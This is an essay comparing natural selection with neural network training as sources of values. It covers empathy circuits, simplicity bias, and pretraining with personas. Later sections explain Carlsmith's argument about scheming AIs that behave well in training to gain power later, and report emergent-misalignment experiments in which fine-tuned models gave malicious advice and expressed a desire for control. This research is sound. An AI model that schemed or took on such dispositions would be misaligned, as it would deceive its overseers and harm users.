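To care how Anna feels, the child must represent her feelings as hers. Byrnes proposes that when we notice another person, the brain briefly stops attending to the state of its own body. If Anna is crying, the thought of her then calls up the idea of distress, and a predictor that learned from the child's own distress responds to it. An innate signal also marks that the child is thinking about another person, so the steering circuits treat the distress as Anna's.

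The child's response then depends on a setting that runs from friend to enemy. Pleasant experiences with Anna, including the smiles, push the setting towards friend, so that her distress feels bad to the child and her pleasure feels good. The child therefore learns to comfort her. Years later it may worry about her when she is in another country and it can't see her face, because predictors have attached the whole response to the idea of Anna. The genome doesn't need to contain the concept of a friend for this to happen.

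If the setting is "enemy", the responses reverse and the child enjoys seeing Anna cry. Byrnes thinks the same circuit also explains why people want others to like them. It responds strongly to eye contact, and someone making eye contact with you is usually thinking about you, so you learn to want that person to be pleased with you in particular. A single innate circuit can therefore lead to compassion, spite or a craving for admiration, depending on a person's temperament and whom they meet.

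Byrnes is confident about the detectors and predictors, but calls the specific social circuits he proposes speculative and oversimplified. In experiments, rats will free a trapped rat if they feel friendly towards it. That would fit a friend-or-enemy setting, but he concedes that rats might just find the squeaks of a contented rat rewarding.

He also disagrees with Beren Millidge about whether empathy needs its own brain circuit. Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy follows naturally from the way brains learn to predict reward. This resembles Yudkowsky and Soares's suggestion that when our ancestors imagined what others felt, they came to feel some of it themselves. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that brains easily learn to feel differently about similar things, such as tofu and feta, so a brain could also learn that someone else's stubbed toe doesn't hurt. If he is right,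 a species could become very good at predicting its neighbours without feeling anything for them, and human kindness depends on fairly specific inherited circuitry.

### Why selection leaves things for learning to finish

Even where genes could specify something, selection may put little pressure on them to do so. Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated organisms with 20 possible connections in their brains. Only one arrangement was useful, and getting 19 connections right was no better than getting none right. There are 2²⁰ arrangements, or about a million, so evolution without learning could find the right one only by chance.

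Each connection had its own gene, which could switch the connection on, switch it off or leave it to learning. During its life, an organism tried random settings for the connections left to learning and stopped if it found the good arrangement. The table shows its chances of finding that arrangement if all its other connections are correct and it has time for 1,000 trials.

| Connections left to learning | Chance of success per trial | Chance of success in 1,000 trials |
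|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 3% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 62% |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | almost 100% |

According to *Cooperation as well as learning* (2024), learning gives value to a subset of the required genes that would otherwise be useless. Selection can then improve the genes step by step, although no organism passes on what it has learned. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, evolution with learning found the good arrangement after producing far fewer than a million organisms, while evolution without learning never found it. Part of the difficulty was that an organism that had the good arrangement by luck would usually mate with one that didn't, and their offspring would lose it.

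Selection also nearly stopped before all the connections were fixed in the genome, because fixing the last few brought very little benefit. For an organism that leaves ten connections to learning, fixing one more gene raises the chance of success from 62 to 86 per cent. An organism that leaves five needs only about 32 trials on average, so fixing another gene saves it 16 trials out of 1,000.

The same should hold for values. If nearly every child in every generation learns to love the people who raise it, genes that specified the love more fully would bring almost no advantage. Values learned this way can be very uniform while children's surroundings are uniform, then vary a great deal once those surroundings change. But Hinton and Nowlan's example is extreme, and they say that the Baldwin effect matters little where selection can already increase fitness gradually without help from learning.

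Hinton and Nowlan's organisms also had to recognise the good arrangement when they found it. The two researchers note that organisms need this ability before the Baldwin effect can operate, and that some traits now fixed by genes may once have been goals that an organism's ancestors pursued. Selection has to supply the standard of success that a learner needs.

In a 1991 simulation, David Ackley and Michael Littman let the standard that guides learning evolve. Each creature inherited two networks. One rated the creature's situation and stayed fixed for life. The other chose actions and learned to favor those that led to higher-rated situations. The researchers didn't specify what the creatures should value, but lineages with poor ratings of their situations left fewer descendants. Populations that combined evolution with learning survived to the end of the simulation more often than those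 with only one of the two.

The inherited standard doesn't have to match fitness in that design, and Satinder Singh and colleagues showed in 2010 why it often shouldn't. They searched for the reward function that would give a simulated animal the greatest fitness, which it could gain only by eating food from boxes. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first half of the animal's life. The best reward functions still rewarded it for opening boxes, so it spent its youth practising a skill it would need later. Learning takes time, and an animal that found only food rewarding would have had nothing to learn from until the food appeared.

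### Shaping the learner or shaping the mind

Pope thinks these two loops make evolution a misleading guide to AI. Each generation of animals learns over a lifetime, and nearly everything it has learned is lost when it dies. Selection then slightly shifts the balance of traits. It sets how an animal learns, and the rest comes from the animal's experiences. On this account, people like ice cream because they ate some and found it rewarding, and their ancestors were never selected for how they responded to ice cream.

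Gradient descent changes the weights of the model that people will use, so if the model shows a preference its developers dislike, they can keep training it. Selection can't change what a living adult wants, so training should have more control over values than selection does. Pope also regards ancient and modern people as separate training runs, because they learned from different experiences. He therefore rejects the common description of humans as minds that evolution trained on the savannah and then released into the modern world. He concludes that our indifference to the number of our descendants is no evidence about whether AI systems will want what their developers train them to want.

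The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit disputes the claim that what an animal learns is lost when it dies. Parents teach their young, the young imitate their parents, mothers pass on hormones and microbes, and beavers leave dams behind. In parts of the monkey cortex, about 10 per cent of neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it, which Kulveit takes to be machinery for copying. If animals were passing on information in these ways long before humans existed, the ability to pass on more of it may not be what set us apart. He suggests that the decisive event may have been culture becoming an evolutionary process of its own, in which ideas compete to spread from brain to brain. He adds that evolution has kept the brains of every other species mostly aligned with fitness.

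Even if these channels carry little general knowledge without language, they can still pass on values, which can require far less information. A young animal can learn whom to fear by watching its mother flinch. Kulveit's reply weakens Pope's explanation of why human abilities grew so fast more than it weakens his point about values, because an animal that copies its parents still acquires its wants during its own life. If anything, copying gives genes less control over those wants.

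Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read commentary on AI, argues that the human case is at least some evidence. If people had turned out to be consciously devoted to spreading their genes, he says, everyone would have found that reassuring about AI, so the opposite finding must be at least slightly worrying. Pope answers that the two loops would have produced the mismatch whether or not optimisation in general tends to produce minds that want something other than what they were optimised for.

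They disagree about how sure we can be that the two loops alone would have produced the human mismatch. Suppose we start out 50 per cent confident that the general tendency exists, and that the tendency would make the mismatch 99 per cent likely. If the two loops alone would have made the mismatch 95 per cent likely, seeing it raises our confidence in the tendency only to 51 per cent. If they would have made it 50 per cent likely, our confidence rises to 66 per cent.

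Samuelson and Swinkels's model supports Mowshowitz here. Their animal never learns, so it has no inner loop, yet selection still gives it a taste for food. The model requires a reward for results and a poor grasp of what leads to them, and a network in training can have both. The human case is therefore some evidence that training can produce proxies too. Pope's point about correction still holds, since developers can keep working on a network whose proxies they have noticed. That advantage shrinks if they only design a reward and then leave a system to learn by itself for a long time, because they are then in much the same position as the genome.

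### What cultures share and where they differ

Culture shapes much of what the genome leaves open. Pope estimates that even if only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns reaches the next, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. The estimate is rough because it equates each update in a brain with one step of selection. But values have certainly changed faster than genes could. Societies that had accepted slavery for centuries came to condemn it within a few generations.

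Genes help people learn from their culture. Babies have an inborn tendency to attend to faces, emotional expressions and deliberate movements, according to *Cecelia Heyes, Cognitive Gadgets*, a review of a book on how people acquire their ways of thinking. The review also describes our long childhood as an adaptation for learning from others. The drive to be liked that Byrnes describes would also help, because a child who wants the approval of the people around it will learn to value what they value, such as skill at hunting or knowledge of scripture.

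Some values turn up almost everywhere. People like sweet food, hate pain, become attached to those who raise them and want others to think well of them. Anthropologists who compared records from 60 societies found that people nearly always approved of certain kinds of cooperation, such as helping relatives and returning favours. Cultures differ mostly in how they apply these values. They disagree about which animals are food, how many people one may marry, which cousins count as close family, what deserves admiration, and whether a stranger is a guest or a threat.

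Culture can also lead people to reject what selection favoured. Monks and nuns in several religions have given up having children, and their communities have honoured them for it. Mowshowitz points out that this limits how many people can live this way, since new members must always come from other people's children. So selection does restrain culture, but it takes generations to act, and a culture can now change a great deal within one lifetime.

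Values that vary between groups are better evidence about the genome than values that don't. If groups with almost the same genes disagree about whether revenge is a duty, genes can't have settled the question. Agreement is harder to interpret, because people could learn the same values from situations they all face. Every human infant depends on adults, and every group has to share food and settle quarrels, which could teach people to value loyalty and fair dealing. Hinton and Nowlan's result gives a reason to expect this, because selection only weakly favors genetically encoding what everyone learns in childhood anyway.

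The genome seems to confine people to a fairly narrow set of basic concerns while leaving wide room in what they attach those concerns to. The same capacity for compassion can cover a single clan or all of humanity, and the same desire for admiration can lead someone to become a nurse or a conqueror. These differences matter enormously to people outside the group. They arise within one species whose members have nearly identical genes, so species that evolved separately, with different innate rewards, could differ from one another considerably more.

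## Which solutions each process tends to find

Evolution leaves much of a mind to be determined by experience. A training set also leaves much of a network undetermined, because many settings of the weights fit the same data but produce different behavior on other inputs.

Suppose an assistant sees seven yes-or-no facts about a conversation, such as whether the user is upset and whether the truth is unwelcome, and must decide whether to speak plainly. The facts can combine in 2⁷ = 128 ways. A policy gives an answer for each combination, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible policies, or about 3 × 10³⁸. If trainers supply the right answer for 64 of the combinations, 2⁶⁴ policies still fit, or about 2 × 10¹⁹. These policies split evenly on whether to speak plainly in each of the other 64 combinations. The network's answers there depend on its inductive bias, which is its tendency to reach some solutions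 sooner than others that fit the training data equally well.

### Random weights favour simple functions

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) measured this bias in a network with seven binary inputs, two layers of 40 neurons and one binary output. They gave the network random weights ten billion times and recorded which of the 2¹²⁸ possible functions it computed each time. If all functions were equally likely, they would almost certainly never have seen the same one twice, but a few came up often. The *r*-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(89*r*), so the most common one turned up about once in 89 tries. If this pattern holds for every function, the rarest would turn up about once in 3 × 10⁴⁰ tries.

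The common functions were all simple, as a general result about random inputs predicts:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK + b)

Here P(f) is the probability that random weights produce the function f, K approximates the length of f's shortest description, and a and b are constants that depend on the kind of network. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated K by compressing the list of f's 128 outputs. A policy of always speaking plainly gives 128 identical answers and compresses to almost nothing, while a policy with no pattern hardly compresses at all. The formula gives an upper limit on P(f), so complex functions can't be common, though simple ones can still be rare. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves that limit.

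The reason is that a simple function puts few constraints on the weights. If a network had 100 on-off switches instead of weights, a function that needed 20 of them in particular positions would leave the other 80 free, so 2⁸⁰ settings would produce it. A function that needed 30 would have only 2⁷⁰ settings, about a thousandth as many.

### How much the optimizer adds

Valle-Pérez and colleagues assumed that gradient descent picks roughly evenly among the weight settings that fit the data. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They trained between 10,000 and a million copies of the same small network, each from different random starting weights, and counted how often each function appeared. They then estimated how often each would appear if one drew weights at random and kept only the networks that fitted the training data. Drawing them would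 take far too long, so they used an approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks.

In the main experiment, the networks learned to tell odd from even handwritten digits from 10,000 images. A network's function was defined as its answers to 100 new images, which allows about 10³⁰ possible functions. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90 per cent of the outcomes of both gradient descent and random drawing. The probability of a given function under one method was typically within a factor of ten of its probability under the other. Results were similar for pictures of clothing, for film reviews, and for several other training methods, including Adam.

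The preference for simple functions comes mostly from the network itself, and the optimizer adds a smaller bias. The trained networks got 1.88 per cent of the new images wrong on average, compared with 1.61 per cent under random drawing, and changing the number of examples Adam used per step slightly shifted the probabilities. Such differences hardly matter for explaining why networks work at all, but they could matter more for values, since a tenfold difference in probability could mean that a disposition appears in 50 per cent of models rather than 5 per cent.

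These studies couldn't rule out that something else about the networks explained their success, because nobody could change the bias much. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) weakened it in certain networks by starting them with larger random weights. They trained the networks on half of the 128 cases and tested them on the other half. When the right answers followed a simple pattern, the strongly biased network made far fewer mistakes than the weakly biased one. A learner that picked uniformly at random from all the functions that fit the training cases did no better than chance. All three did badly when the right answers had hardly any pattern.

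Slightly weakening the bias toward simplicity matters because complex functions are so numerous. Each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of functions, and in the strongly biased network it also roughly halves the probability of each. These effects cancel, so before it sees data the network is about equally likely to land on any level of complexity. If each extra bit instead divided the probability of each function by 2^0.9, or about 1.87, functions of 100 bits would together be 256 times as likely as functions of 20 bits. In the most weakly biased network, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but complex functions were so numerous that the network was more likely to land on one of them, and training did not correct this.

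All of these networks were small and sorted inputs into a few classes. According to the 2025 study, much of the recent progress of large models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimizer adds, including its ability to learn useful features, so the optimizer's share could be larger in a language model.

### Evolution meets simple forms first

In *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) found a similar bias in evolution. They simulated how proteins assemble into larger complexes, using square tiles whose edges stick together according to instructions in a genome. Of the 13,079,255 possible 16-tile shapes, only 17 look the same after a quarter turn. Those 17 made up about 30 per cent of the shapes that took over the simulated populations, even though every 16-tile shape had the same fitness.

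Johnston and colleagues explain this with monkeys at typewriters. A monkey typing digits at random needs 1,000 correct keystrokes to produce "01" 500 times in a row. If a computer runs whatever the monkey types as a program, 21 correct keystrokes are enough, because a program that short can print the whole string. Genes work more like the program, since an organism grows by carrying out their instructions. A symmetric shape can reuse the same instructions, so it needs fewer of them and random mutation produces it far more often. A variant that mutation produces often may then take over before a rarer one appears, sometimes even if the rarer one would be fitter.

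Real molecules fit this account. Most natural protein complexes are symmetric too. RNA molecules 30 letters long could fold in about 3 million ways, but a database of natural ones contains only 17,603 of these. How often random sequences produce a fold predicts fairly well how common it is in the database.

Evidence about bodies and brains is much thinner. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* describes the same bias in biomorphs, the branching figures that Richard Dawkins invented to illustrate how bodies develop, but states that clear evidence in real development will be harder to find. Johnston and colleagues say the bias may also be weak in traits that many genes affect and that already vary a lot. Boldness and patience are probably such traits. The bias towards simplicity may therefore help explain which new circuits arise, but it does little to explain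 how bold or patient a species becomes once it has them.

### Which process favours simplicity more?

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that natural selection favours simple solutions "much more sharply" than gradient descent does. Their argument about friendship and honesty depends partly on this claim.

The experiments do not support the claim as it stands. In both processes, the probability of a solution falls exponentially with its complexity, and the same formula limits that probability. Nobody can yet say in which process it falls faster, because Johnston and colleagues measured complexity by counting kinds of sticky edge, while the network researchers counted compressed bits. The evidence also comes largely from one circle of researchers, since the Oxford physicist Ard Louis took part in all four studies with tiles and networks.

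A small genome favours simple solutions and also caps how complex a solution can be, as in the experiments that grew a large network from a small one. Mingard and colleagues imposed a similar cap in 2025 by discarding every function above a chosen complexity. Once the cap was high enough to allow the right function, raising it further made an unbiased learner steadily worse but hardly affected the network strongly biased towards simple functions, which rarely chose needlessly complex ones anyway. A strong enough bias can therefore keep a network's solutions simple without a genome's limit.

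What can overcome this bias is data. In the 2025 study's approximation, the chance that a network ends up with a function f after *m* training examples is proportional to

P(f)(1 − ε)^m

where ε is the share of all cases that f gets wrong. Suppose the rule "agree with the user" is right in 99 per cent of cases, and a rule with exceptions is always right but takes 100 more bits to describe. If each bit halves the probability, the simple rule starts out 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely. Each example then reduces its chance by 1 per cent relative to the other rule, so the two are level after about 6,900 examples. After 20,000, the simple rule has practically no chance.

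Language model training provides far more feedback than natural selection does. Yudkowsky and Soares may therefore be right that gradient descent learns many more separate patterns, even if its preference for simplicity is no weaker. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue about AI alignment, finds the same difference encouraging. She argues that evolution's sparse reward left room for many odd drives, while dense feedback ties a trained model closely to what its developers show it.

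Dense feedback can separate two rules only if they differ on some training example. Otherwise the network's bias determines which one it learns, however much similar data is added. In a 2023 experiment by Langosco and colleagues, a program learned to play a video game in which the coin it was supposed to collect was always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to go right and ignored the coin when the researchers moved it. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training episodes fixed the problem.

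The simplest rule is not always the one people want. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends distrusting very simple solutions to hard problems, because they tend to rely on superficial features that happen to work in training.

### What the architecture adds

A network's architecture helps determine which functions it can easily represent. Mingard and colleagues saw this in 2020 when they added max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small patch of an image. A function that got only one of the 100 test images wrong became more likely, both among randomly drawn networks and among trained ones.

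A language model's architecture is a stack of layers. In each layer, attention lets the calculation for the current token use earlier tokens, giving more weight to those the network has learned to treat as relevant, and a further step then transforms the result. Every token passes through the same number of layers, so the model can't take more successive steps on a hard one. Writing out its reasoning allows more steps, because each new token adds another pass through the layers. At roughly 500 steps per token, Llama 3.1 405B can take up to about 500,000 steps over 1,000 tokens of written reasoning.

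A limit on depth, the number of successive steps a model can compute without writing anything down, mostly affects ability. For example, a model may be unable to multiply two long numbers without writing out the working. Depth matters for values when acting on a value takes a long calculation. Like a limited energy budget, limited depth makes it harder to keep working out when a lie is safe. Written reasoning lets the model take more steps, but it also leaves a record that people can check, as long as the writing reflects how the model reached its answer.

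Attention could matter for values too. It lets any detail of a conversation affect the response, so a model can have one disposition in conversations that look like tests and another in the rest, though attention doesn't make this split likely.

### Counting goals

The fear of planned dishonesty often rests on how many goals could lead to it. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks whether advanced AIs might perform well in training in order to gain power later, which he calls scheming. Suppose an AI's only long-term goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. If good behaviour prevents its trainers from changing that goal, it has a reason to behave well until it can get more computers. An AI that wanted almost anything else on a large scale would have the same reason. Far fewer goals would make an AI behave well without such a plan. If goals that lead to scheming are that much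 more common, training seems quite likely to produce one. Carlsmith puts the chance of scheming at about 25 per cent for a goal-directed AI somewhat above human level that understands its own training, if developers use ordinary methods.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. Their example is a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the functions that fit all 992 examples far outnumber the atoms in the universe, and nearly all of them give wrong answers to new problems. Yet the network learned to solve problems it had not seen. Networks can easily represent bad solutions, too. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were almost perfect on their training data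 and no better than chance on new data. The weights of these networks were close to those that ordinary training finds, but ordinary training doesn't end up there.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which treats all possibilities as equally likely if there is no reason to favour any of them. The principle gives different answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a 2026 blog post, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, then draw a random line across the circle. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if one picks its two ends at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the line's midpoint at random inside the circle.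 One can't say which answer is right without knowing how the line was drawn. Similarly, one can't say which way of counting goals gives the right probabilities without knowing how training picks among them.

Defenders of the counting argument reply that it doesn't require all goals to be equally likely. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay points out that counting and simplicity are equivalent, since a simple function is one that many weight settings produce. When functions are weighted this way, the argument correctly predicts that networks will learn addition. Its predictions about goals depend on how complex the goals are. Suppose the intended goal takes 30 bits to specify, 1,000 unintended goals fit the training data equally well, and each additional bit halves a goal's probability. If each unintended goal takes 25 bits, the intended one has a chance of about 1 in 32,000. Its chance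 rises to about 51 per cent if they take 40 bits each, and to 97 per cent if they take 45.

The commenter adds that a capable schemer would give the right answers whatever its goal. If so, success on new test problems is weaker evidence against scheming than against memorising. This reply is strong only for AIs that can already plan and deceive well, because a network that couldn't do either would gain nothing from a hidden goal.

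Carlsmith also sees reasons why training might not produce schemers. A schemer must work out why good behaviour serves its goal and look for chances to act otherwise, and this extra effort could reduce its reward. Its goal might be simpler than the intended one, but he thinks this advantage is small, because schemers and honest models both need detailed concepts of honesty and human values. Before a model understands that it is in training, training also penalises any long-term goal that leads it to give up reward. Belrose and Pope add that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour completely when it detects a subtle sign that it can escape. They put the chance of spontaneous scheming at 0.1 per cent or less, at least 250 times lower than Carlsmith's estimate for the kind of AI he describes.

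Belrose and Pope also doubt that goals are the right things to count. On their view, a network learns many habits that depend on the context, and a goal is our summary of them. They give the example of a frog that snaps at flies. Its evolution never settled whether it aims at flies or at small black dots, because in a pond small black dots are usually flies. They conclude that selection and training only have to produce the right behaviour in the situations a creature or a model is likely to meet. But a frog in a laboratory full of black pellets will starve if it snaps at dots. Even if we count habits instead of goals, we still have to ask how those habits carry over to new situations.

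In the discussion of the 2026 post, one defender of counting argues that almost any reasonable weighting of the possibilities gives friendly goals a tiny share unless it builds in a lot of specific information. The post's author replies that only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce something as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet selection can produce legs quite reliably. Both could be right, because the selection process can supply the specific information.

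To settle the dispute, researchers would need to measure how often training produces each disposition. With small classifiers they could count outcomes directly, because 100 answers were enough to define a function. For language models, they could train many copies, put them in situations where the possible goals lead to different actions, and count how many copies act on each goal. They would also have to look inside the networks, because a schemer that recognised the test would behave well. Repeating the experiment with less time for reasoning would show whether the extra reasoning that Carlsmith says scheming requires makes it rarer. Random weights would be a poor baseline, because a language model has already learned from trillions of words of human text before developers begin to train its behaviour.

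## What training on human text confines

Pretraining gives a language model detailed knowledge of how people talk, argue, lie and comfort each other. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Heylighen about whether it also gives the model anything like human values.

### What next-token prediction rewards

At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss at that point is

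loss = −log₂ p

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. Suppose a story contains the words "He found her wallet and", and the next word is "returned". A model that gave "returned" a probability of 1/4 has a loss of 2 bits. If training raises this probability to 1/2, the loss falls to 1 bit. Ord's figure of about 3 bits per token is an average of this quantity.

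If 70 of every 100 such stories continue with "returned" and 30 with "kept", a model that gives the two words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has the lowest possible average loss, 0.88 bits. A model that gives "returned" a probability of 0.99 averages 2 bits, and one that gives it 0.3 averages 1.37. Pretraining therefore favours accurate predictions of how people write about honesty, and penalises predicting too much honesty as well as too little.

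No term in the formula refers to what the model prefers, so pretraining can't distinguish between two networks that predict equally well but have different preferences. Preferences enter indirectly, when a developer uses the model to write text and its predictions become choices. A model that has learned only from these stories will return the wallet 70 per cent of the time, or less often if the story has introduced the finder as a thief. Straight after pretraining, a model's choices therefore depend heavily on which character the text seems to be about.

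### The actor and the part

Yudkowsky and Soares call today's models "alien actresses". Extending their comparison with predicting drunken talk, they imagine someone shut in a box who must predict a conversation between two creatures that are more like a jellyfish than like the listener. With trillions of examples and trillions of hours, an intelligent listener could learn to predict it without sharing any of the creatures' feelings.

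A human actor who plays a drunk has a life outside the theatre, and so has preferences of his own to act on when the play ends. But pretraining trains a network only on the performance, so any separate preferences would have to arise as a by-product of learning to predict. That could happen, since a network that can play many parts may develop internal habits that help with all of them. However, the actor argument shows only that predicting kindness doesn't require being kind, which is no reason to think that the model wants something else.

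Kindness also differs from drunkenness. Acting drunk doesn't make anyone drunk, but if values are systematic preferences that guide choices, a model that chose kindly in every situation would have kind values, however it produced those choices. The practical dispute is whether the model would stop choosing kindly in some situations, for instance when it could gain power without anyone noticing.

Heylighen argues that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge because of how they choose words. An answer of 500 words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms, far too many for any system to score against a list of values. A language model instead generates likely continuations directly, and what is likely depends on what the people who wrote its training text thought worth saying and doing. Given the words "Killing innocent people is", it will almost certainly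 continue with something like "wrong" or "evil". Heylighen therefore thinks that language models are an exception to the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

Heylighen's argument relies on people mostly writing what their readers find morally acceptable. But novels, court records and propaganda contain plenty of liars and killers, and the model is trained to predict those texts too. If it ended every murderer's monologue with remorse, it would predict them badly. Heylighen gives a good reason to expect decent answers to ordinary prompts, but a model that gives such answers can also write a monologue for a remorseless murderer.

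*Nature < Nurture for AIs*, an essay arguing that training data matters more than architecture, adds that values are built out of concepts. A machine can't set out to maximise paperclips without some concept of a paperclip. If human text supplies most of a model's concepts, its values will tend to concern things that people recognise, such as promises, pain and fairness. But a nurse and a torturer both have the concept of pain, so shared concepts restrict which things a model can care about far more than whether it favours or opposes them.

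*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter account for general readers, describes the Assistant before post-training as pure role-play and says the basic picture stays the same afterwards. Marks and colleagues leave open whether anything besides the character has goals of its own. If their model is right, how close an assistant's values are to human ones depends on which character training selects and how firmly.

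### One bad habit brings others

A 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues suggests that character traits are linked. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to training on bad advice about health, law, money and other subjects. They tested the models on 44 questions and counted answers as misaligned only if they showed malice or promoted illegal or unethical acts. A model trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money.

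To find out why, Wang and colleagues split the network's internal activity into 2.1 million features and looked for ones that had become more active after retraining. The feature that most controlled the misconduct was strongly active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious too, and suppressing it in the retrained models reduced the misconduct. The researchers suggest that playing a bad character lowers the loss by making bad advice more likely, and that the model takes on the character's other habits as well.

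Reinforcement learning had a similar effect, although it gave the model only a score for each answer. Wang and colleagues infer that general misconduct is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. This fits the earlier point that a few bits of information can strengthen an existing disposition.

The damage was also easy to undo. In a model trained on insecure code, about 120 examples of secure code reduced the rate of misconduct to 0.1 per cent, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 per cent. The model given health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one given secure code, so reducing its general misconduct had not fully removed the original habit.

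The bundles are fairly loose. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misconduct as broad but uneven across questions. In the OpenAI experiments, models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to harm users with further bad advice. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that such training may also damage a model's ability to keep different characters apart. If so, some of the misconduct comes from the model mixing up characters rather than consistently playing a villain.

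Even if human text supplies the villains, more training on stories about villains may not make a model act like one. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested this with four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They searched a million web documents for passages that activated the features behind the misconduct, and found recurring stories of villains, domination and harmful acts. Training on those documents did not reliably make the models misbehave, but training on artificial questions and answers made from the same content did.

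This result supports part of the actor argument, since a model can learn to predict a villain without its assistant becoming one. It also fits the persona account, because the questions and answers show the assistant itself behaving badly. So how a text affects a model's values depends on whom the model associates with the behaviour described.

### Asking models what they prefer

Other researchers have tried to measure models' values directly. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, offered 23 language models repeated choices between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes. These ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers then gave each outcome an average appeal μ and a variance σ², so that the chance of choosing x over y is

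P = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ, the normal distribution function, turns the difference into a probability. If x has an average appeal 1 point higher than y and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. If one set of numbers predicts most of a model's choices, its preferences are coherent in the sense that they fit a single ranking.

The fit improved as models grew larger. A model that chose at random between each pair of outcomes would produce a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in a quarter of all sets of three. The largest models did so less than 1 per cent of the time. Larger models also ranked the outcomes more similarly to one another, which Mazeika and colleagues tentatively attribute to overlap in their pretraining data. Companies also post-train their assistants in similar ways, which could have contributed.

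The shared ranking sometimes differed from what most people would endorse. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. When asked directly, the model might deny valuing one country's people more than another's.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) repeated the comparison of countries with different answer options. When GPT-4o had to favour one country, it showed a ranking, but when it could answer "No preference", it did so in every comparison. A forced choice may make a very slight leaning look like a firm ranking of human lives. The neutral answer may not be the model's true preference either, because post-training may have taught it to answer such questions that way.

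Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models' preferences carry over to slightly changed cases. For example, a model that chooses a modest gain in religious freedom over some other outcome should also choose a larger gain over that outcome. They wrote 100 ladders of seven increasingly good outcomes and compared every step with the same 30 statements. Each sequence of seven comparisons with one statement passed if the model never became less likely to choose the ladder's outcome as it improved. On average, 59.5 per cent of sequences passed, although when models compared two steps of a ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3 per cent of the time.

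Most sequences rose overall, but the test is strict, and one small dip fails a whole sequence. Larger models were not consistently more coherent in this test. Three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from smallest to largest, scored 25.3, 54.1 and 41.3 per cent. Letting them reason before answering helped more than increasing their size, and raised the scores to 58.2, 74.3 and 58.6 per cent.

Ajayi and colleagues also tested GLM-4.5, an open model, before and after post-training. The pretrained version passed 10.1 per cent of the time and the post-trained version 79.5 per cent, as one would expect if pretraining supplies many characters and post-training settles on one. But the comparison exaggerates the difference, because the researchers scored the pretrained version by its exact probabilities, where even a tiny dip counts against it. Those probabilities followed a rising trend as closely as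 most other models' choices did.

Even coherent answers may have little to do with behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman (*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, 2026) worked out how each of seven models ranked a set of outcomes, and could predict 94.4 per cent of each model's remaining choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. If a piece won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked high or low. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance.

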